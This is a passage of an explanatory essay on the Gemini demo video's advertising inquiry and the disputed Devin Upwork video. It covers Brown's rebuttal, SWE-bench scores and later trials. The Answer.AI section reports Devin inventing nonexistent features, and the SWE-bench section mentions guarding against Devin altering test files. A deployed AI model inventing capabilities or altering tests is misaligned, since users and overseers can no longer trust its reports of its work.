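The video stayed up for another nine months. On 12 September 2024, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that checks whether advertising is truthful, announced the end of an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. It had opened the inquiry as part of its routine monitoring.

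Google voluntarily unlisted the standalone video, which keeps it out of search results, and agreed not to post it on other channels. It can still be viewed alongside the blog post that explains how Google made it. The National Advertising Division "did not review the claims on their merits", according to *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), a statement from its parent organisation, BBB National Programs. But for compliance purposes, the division treats the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them. Google said it was "pleased to accept" this resolution.

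The division neither found the video deceptive nor cleared it. According to Kelley Drye's account of the case, the division was not concerned that people who saw the video together with the post would be misled. That arrangement puts the explanation next to the video, whereas in December 2023 it was behind a "more" button and a link.

### Live conversation arrives

The public could first talk to Gemini over a live camera in December 2024, a year after the video. Google added "Stream Realtime" to AI Studio, its website for developers, and general users could try it for free, according to Beebom's *Here’s How You Can Try Google’s Project Astra (Kind of)*. Later that month, *Gemini 2.0* (Solovyev and Basu Mallick, 2024) described the interface that lets developers build the same ability into their own apps.

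Google began bringing Gemini Live's camera and screen sharing to phones in March 2025, and by 7 April it was extending them to all Gemini app users with a Pixel 9 or Galaxy S25 (Sheth, 2025, *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*). On 16 April it promised them to every Android user of the app (Engadget, 2025, *Gemini live video and screen sharing is now free for Android users*). In May it made live camera conversation free on iPhones as well (Google, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*). In March 2026, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) introduced a newer model in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, which they said could respond "at the speed of conversation".

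The live system still works from still frames, which developers' software sends at one per second, according to Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams*. Using stills was therefore not the real fault of the 2023 demo. The important change is that software now captures the frames automatically, so nobody selects the most informative ones.

Gemini was still poor at the cup trick from video in early 2026. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested models on recorded clips, which are easier than a live feed in that there is no deadline. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on an existing set of cup games, but many of these used cups that were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the ball without following it. On the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected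 from guessing. It did no better on new computer-generated videos, and it often described swaps when the cups had not moved.

Liu and Lee also found that a different model got more than 90% right after they trained it to write out the path of each object before answering. This makes Chen's prompt look more important, because its "empty, empty, ball" format had likewise made Gemini write down the ball's position after each swap. The live product's rate of one frame per second is a further limit. Liu and Lee calculate that a model needs at least two frames of a swap to follow it, so each swap would have to take about two seconds.

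Models have improved quickly on this kind of task. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.1 got all 56 unreleased card-shuffling videos right. The researchers made the videos with Liu and Lee's generator. The test again used recorded video, and GPT-6.1 is a competitor's model, but the result means that the failures of March were not a lasting limit.

Live tests are harder. *OmniInteract* (May 2026) tested how well assistants responded to 250 videos as they played. The best system scored 0.368 out of 1 for giving good answers at the right time. When one instruction called for a series of responses, such as guiding someone through the steps of a task, the best score was 0.052.

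The hardest part of the 2023 video to reproduce is still the model speaking up without being asked a question. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested the live version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on first-person video of people doing physical tasks, mostly in silence. It spoke on average 0.25 times per session, because it mainly waits for the user to talk. Two of OpenAI's live models also spoke less than once per session. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an old model by then, but *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, November 2026) says that even newer systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live, respond only to earlier questions, standing instructions or preset rules. Li, Guan and colleagues were introducing a Huawei model meant to start conversations itself, so they had an interest in the contrast. A user can now ask Gemini to watch for something and speak when it happens, but in the video it named a game that nobody on screen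 had asked it to look for.

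## Cognition's 2024 video of Devin doing an Upwork job

The dispute over Devin began four months after the one over Gemini, when few people outside Cognition could try the product. Devin is a coding agent that takes a task described in ordinary language, plans the work, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. It works on its own virtual computer, with a shell (a window for typing commands), a code editor and a web browser.

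Cognition, the startup that makes Devin, announced it on 12 March 2024, gave a few people early access and put everyone else on a waiting list. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), the launch post by the company's chief executive, included short videos of Devin at work. One was about the freelancing site Upwork. Wu wrote that Cognition had "even tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too!" According to the caption, Devin "writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model" and then compiles a report.

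The company made stronger versions of this claim elsewhere. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, Cognition said Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". According to Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Cognition claimed with the video that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on the site. Some reporters treated these claims as proven. A VentureBeat article excerpted on Slashdot said the startup had "demonstrated" that Devin could handle Upwork projects.

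### Brown's rebuttal

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video that went through Cognition's frame by frame. Brown had worked as a developer for over 37 years, including at Amazon and IBM (Larson, *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*). He uses AI coding tools himself and found Devin's performance unsurprising for the time. He wrote that he bothered with a rebuttal only because the company "lied about what Devin could do in the video description" and so many people repeated the claim (quoted in Santo 2024).

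His most important point was that Devin did the wrong job. The customer wanted to run existing image-recognition models from a public code repository. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the job post, which says "Your deliverable will be detailed instructions" for doing this on EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers. But Cognition gave Devin only the post's first sentence, about wanting to run the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin then wrote code, ran a model and produced a report. Anyone can check this point by comparing the job post with what Devin received and made.

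Devin wasn't at fault for ignoring the customer's request for instructions, because Cognition hadn't pasted in the whole post. It had just got a model running, so it might have written decent instructions if it had seen the request. But the customer would have needed to know much more. Brown's list, reproduced in *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), includes which type of server to rent, how to install software that was four years out of date, and how to get the images onto the server and the results off it. Brown thought a human engineer would have started by discussing these things with the customer, which he called the difficult part of the job. The customer, a computer vision engineer named Felipe, later made his own video about what Devin got wrong.

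Brown next argued that the bugs Devin finds and fixes in Cognition's video were its own mistakes. Viewers would naturally assume that the bugs were in the customer's repository, but that repository is public, and when Brown looked there for the files Devin was fixing, some of them didn't exist. He inferred that Devin had written them itself. Palazzolo, who covered the rebuttal for The Information, was more cautious, writing that Devin had "likely" created the bugs. Brown's inference is a good one, though, because some of the errors were of a kind that human programmers hardly ever make. An agent needs to be able to fix its own errors, as programmers routinely do, but this is much less impressive than repairing a stranger's code.

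Some of Devin's on-screen work was also clumsy. At one point it requested the first five lines of a file, and then the last five of those five lines.

Brown also argued that hardly any of the coding was necessary. The instructions in the repository's README still worked after he changed one line. To reproduce Devin's results, he only had to set up a server and "run literally two commands with the right paths". Readers can check the README, but it's a guess that Devin overlooked it. The phrase "two commands" also makes the job sound smaller than it was. The customer mainly wanted help setting up the server, and according to 80 Level he had been unable to get the different software versions to work together. Still, Brown was right that Devin's long plan, with its many ticked boxes, made the work look harder than it needed to be.

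The edited video makes Devin look quick, but the timestamps in its chat window run over many hours and into the next day. Palazzolo gives the total as "six-plus hours". Brown needed about 30 minutes to do what the customer had asked. The timestamps only show when messages appeared, so Devin may have spent some of those hours waiting for a person to reply. Brown also had an advantage if he timed himself after studying the video. A slow agent can still be worth having if it is cheap and needs little attention, but viewers couldn't judge that from a video with the delay edited out.

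Critics also noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition searched for this kind of job. That is weak evidence of anything improper, since freelancers also search for work they can do. As with Duplex, the public doesn't know how many other jobs the company tried.

Brown was harshest about Cognition's claim that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work, which he called "just a lie". The video shows no payment. Devin may have earned money on some other Upwork job, but Cognition made the video and must have known what was in it, so it is unlikely to have written that description by accident.

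Brown called what Devin did "kind of impressive" and did not accuse Cognition of faking the run. He said, "I just wish the company had been truthful and took the win". No evidence has emerged that a person secretly did Devin's work. The video is best described as a real but edited run of a shortened task, presented with false claims.

### No reply on the blog

Cognition did not answer Brown on its blog, which lists no posts between a benchmark report on 15 March 2024 and a product update on 5 June. Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann quotes a response from the company, so any response it made elsewhere attracted little notice. There is no known correction to the video or its description. In June 2026 the launch post still included the sentence about Upwork.

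### 79 issues out of 570

Cognition's launch post also included much better evidence for Devin than the Upwork video, a score on SWE-bench. This benchmark consists of 2,294 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each is an issue that someone reported and a programmer later fixed, adding at least one test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. The AI system gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and it succeeds only if the code passes all the tests after its changes.

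Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how the company tested Devin on the benchmark. Cognition randomly picked 570 issues, about a quarter of the total, and Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each issue and no help from people during the run. Cognition deleted later versions of the code so that Devin couldn't copy the real fix, and restored the test files afterwards in case Devin had altered them. It also published Devin's code changes, which let outsiders check the results.

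The best earlier system, Anthropic's Claude 2, had solved 1.96% of issues when a separate search program chose the files for it, and 4.80% when it was told which files to edit. Devin had to find the files on its own. The comparison still isn't quite fair to Claude 2, because it had to write its answer without running anything, while Devin could run the code and try again. Of Devin's successes, 72% took more than ten minutes. An agent with tools therefore did far better than a model without them, but it's unclear from these results how much of the gain came from Cognition's own work and how much would have come from giving any good model the same tools.

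A score like this is more informative than one chosen job because it counts the failures. Devin failed on 491 of the 570 issues, about six in seven. In one case it edited the wrong part of an algebra program, and in another it made the right kind of change to several files but missed two. The issues were a random sample, so Devin's success rate on the whole benchmark was probably within about three percentage points of this score, between 11% and 17%.

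The Upwork video is compatible with almost any success rate. Even at Devin's SWE-bench rate of 14%, Cognition would have had about a 78% chance of filming at least one success in ten independent tries. The rate on Upwork could be higher or lower, since SWE-bench tasks involve no customers and come with tests that determine whether the work is correct.

Cognition also ran a smaller experiment on 100 issues, in which it showed Devin the final tests along with each issue. Devin's success rate rose to 23%. Part of the benefit came from knowing exactly what the result had to do, the kind of information Cognition left out when it shortened the Upwork post.

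### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Devin went on general sale in December 2024, starting at $500 a month, so outsiders could test it on their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), from the research lab Answer.AI, reports the best-known trial. The lab's staff gave Devin 20 tasks over a month and judged the results themselves. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

| Type of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
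|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The trial started well. Devin moved data from the note-taking app Notion into a Google spreadsheet, which took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's attention. It also built a planet tracker for a user who gave all his instructions by phone. After that, it mostly got stuck or wrote code too convoluted to use. One employee spent several hours trying to get a feature out of Devin, then gave up and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes. Another asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that didn't exist.

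The staff were most bothered that they couldn't predict which tasks would work. In the table, none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, but this may be luck. If the three successes had been spread at random among the 20 tasks, there would have been about a 14% chance that none fell among those nine.

Twenty tasks are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample of programming work, three successes in 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. They weren't a random sample, because one small team chose them, and several depended on tools that Answer.AI uses heavily but most programmers don't. Hamel Husain, one of the testers, said Devin struggled with those tools despite plenty of documentation, while the coding assistant Cursor had no such trouble. Cursor also gives the programmer more control, which the team preferred.

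Another trial from the same month had similar results. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed another. These trials used a newer version of Devin than the one in the Upwork video, but it still usually failed on real work.

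The same engineer had changed his mind by April. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. He was now also paying to use it on personal projects, but still found that it failed when a task got slightly more complex.

### Coding agents by 2026

In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Wu said Devin's early useful work followed a fixed procedure, such as moving code from one system to another. It extended to small bugs and features only by "late summer and early fall", apparently of 2024. His account fits the outside trials better than it fits the launch post, where Cognition had already said in March 2024 that Devin could find and fix bugs on its own.

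The Upwork video showed Devin doing a different task from the one the customer had posted. Coding agents now finish work that Devin could not do in 2024.

Cognition reports that its own use of Devin has grown quickly. Devin made 16% of the company's commits (saved changes to its code) in January 2026 and 80% in March, according to Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, an interview with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan. A commit can be trivial, so the share alone is weak evidence of difficulty. A better sign is that the number of finished changes merged into the company's code rose sevenfold while its engineering staff grew by only about 10%. All these figures come from Cognition, which sells Devin and has every reason to use it as much as possible.

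Cognition says Devin can now split a large job among several copies of itself working in parallel, and repeat a task on a schedule. Anthropic, which supplies models to Cognition, lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among Devin's customers. The list shows that organisations are paying for Devin, but not how often it succeeds.

Evidence from people with nothing to sell is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In a student project at University College Cork that compared several AI coding tools, the best one completed all 17 tasks in under three hours without human intervention. The project also found that software could pass its tests and still not work properly. Newport surveyed more than 300 developers in the winter of 2026 for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, and most described a large change in how they work. One engineer, a former sceptic, guessed that he could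 now do a week's task in two days with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Cognition raised $1 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $26 billion. In TechCrunch's *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026), Wu answered yes and no when asked whether Devin could replace a mid-level programmer, and said, "We’ve never thought about it as replacing humans". The launch post partly supports this. It called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" for engineers, but a few paragraphs later it said that Devin could do freelancers' jobs.
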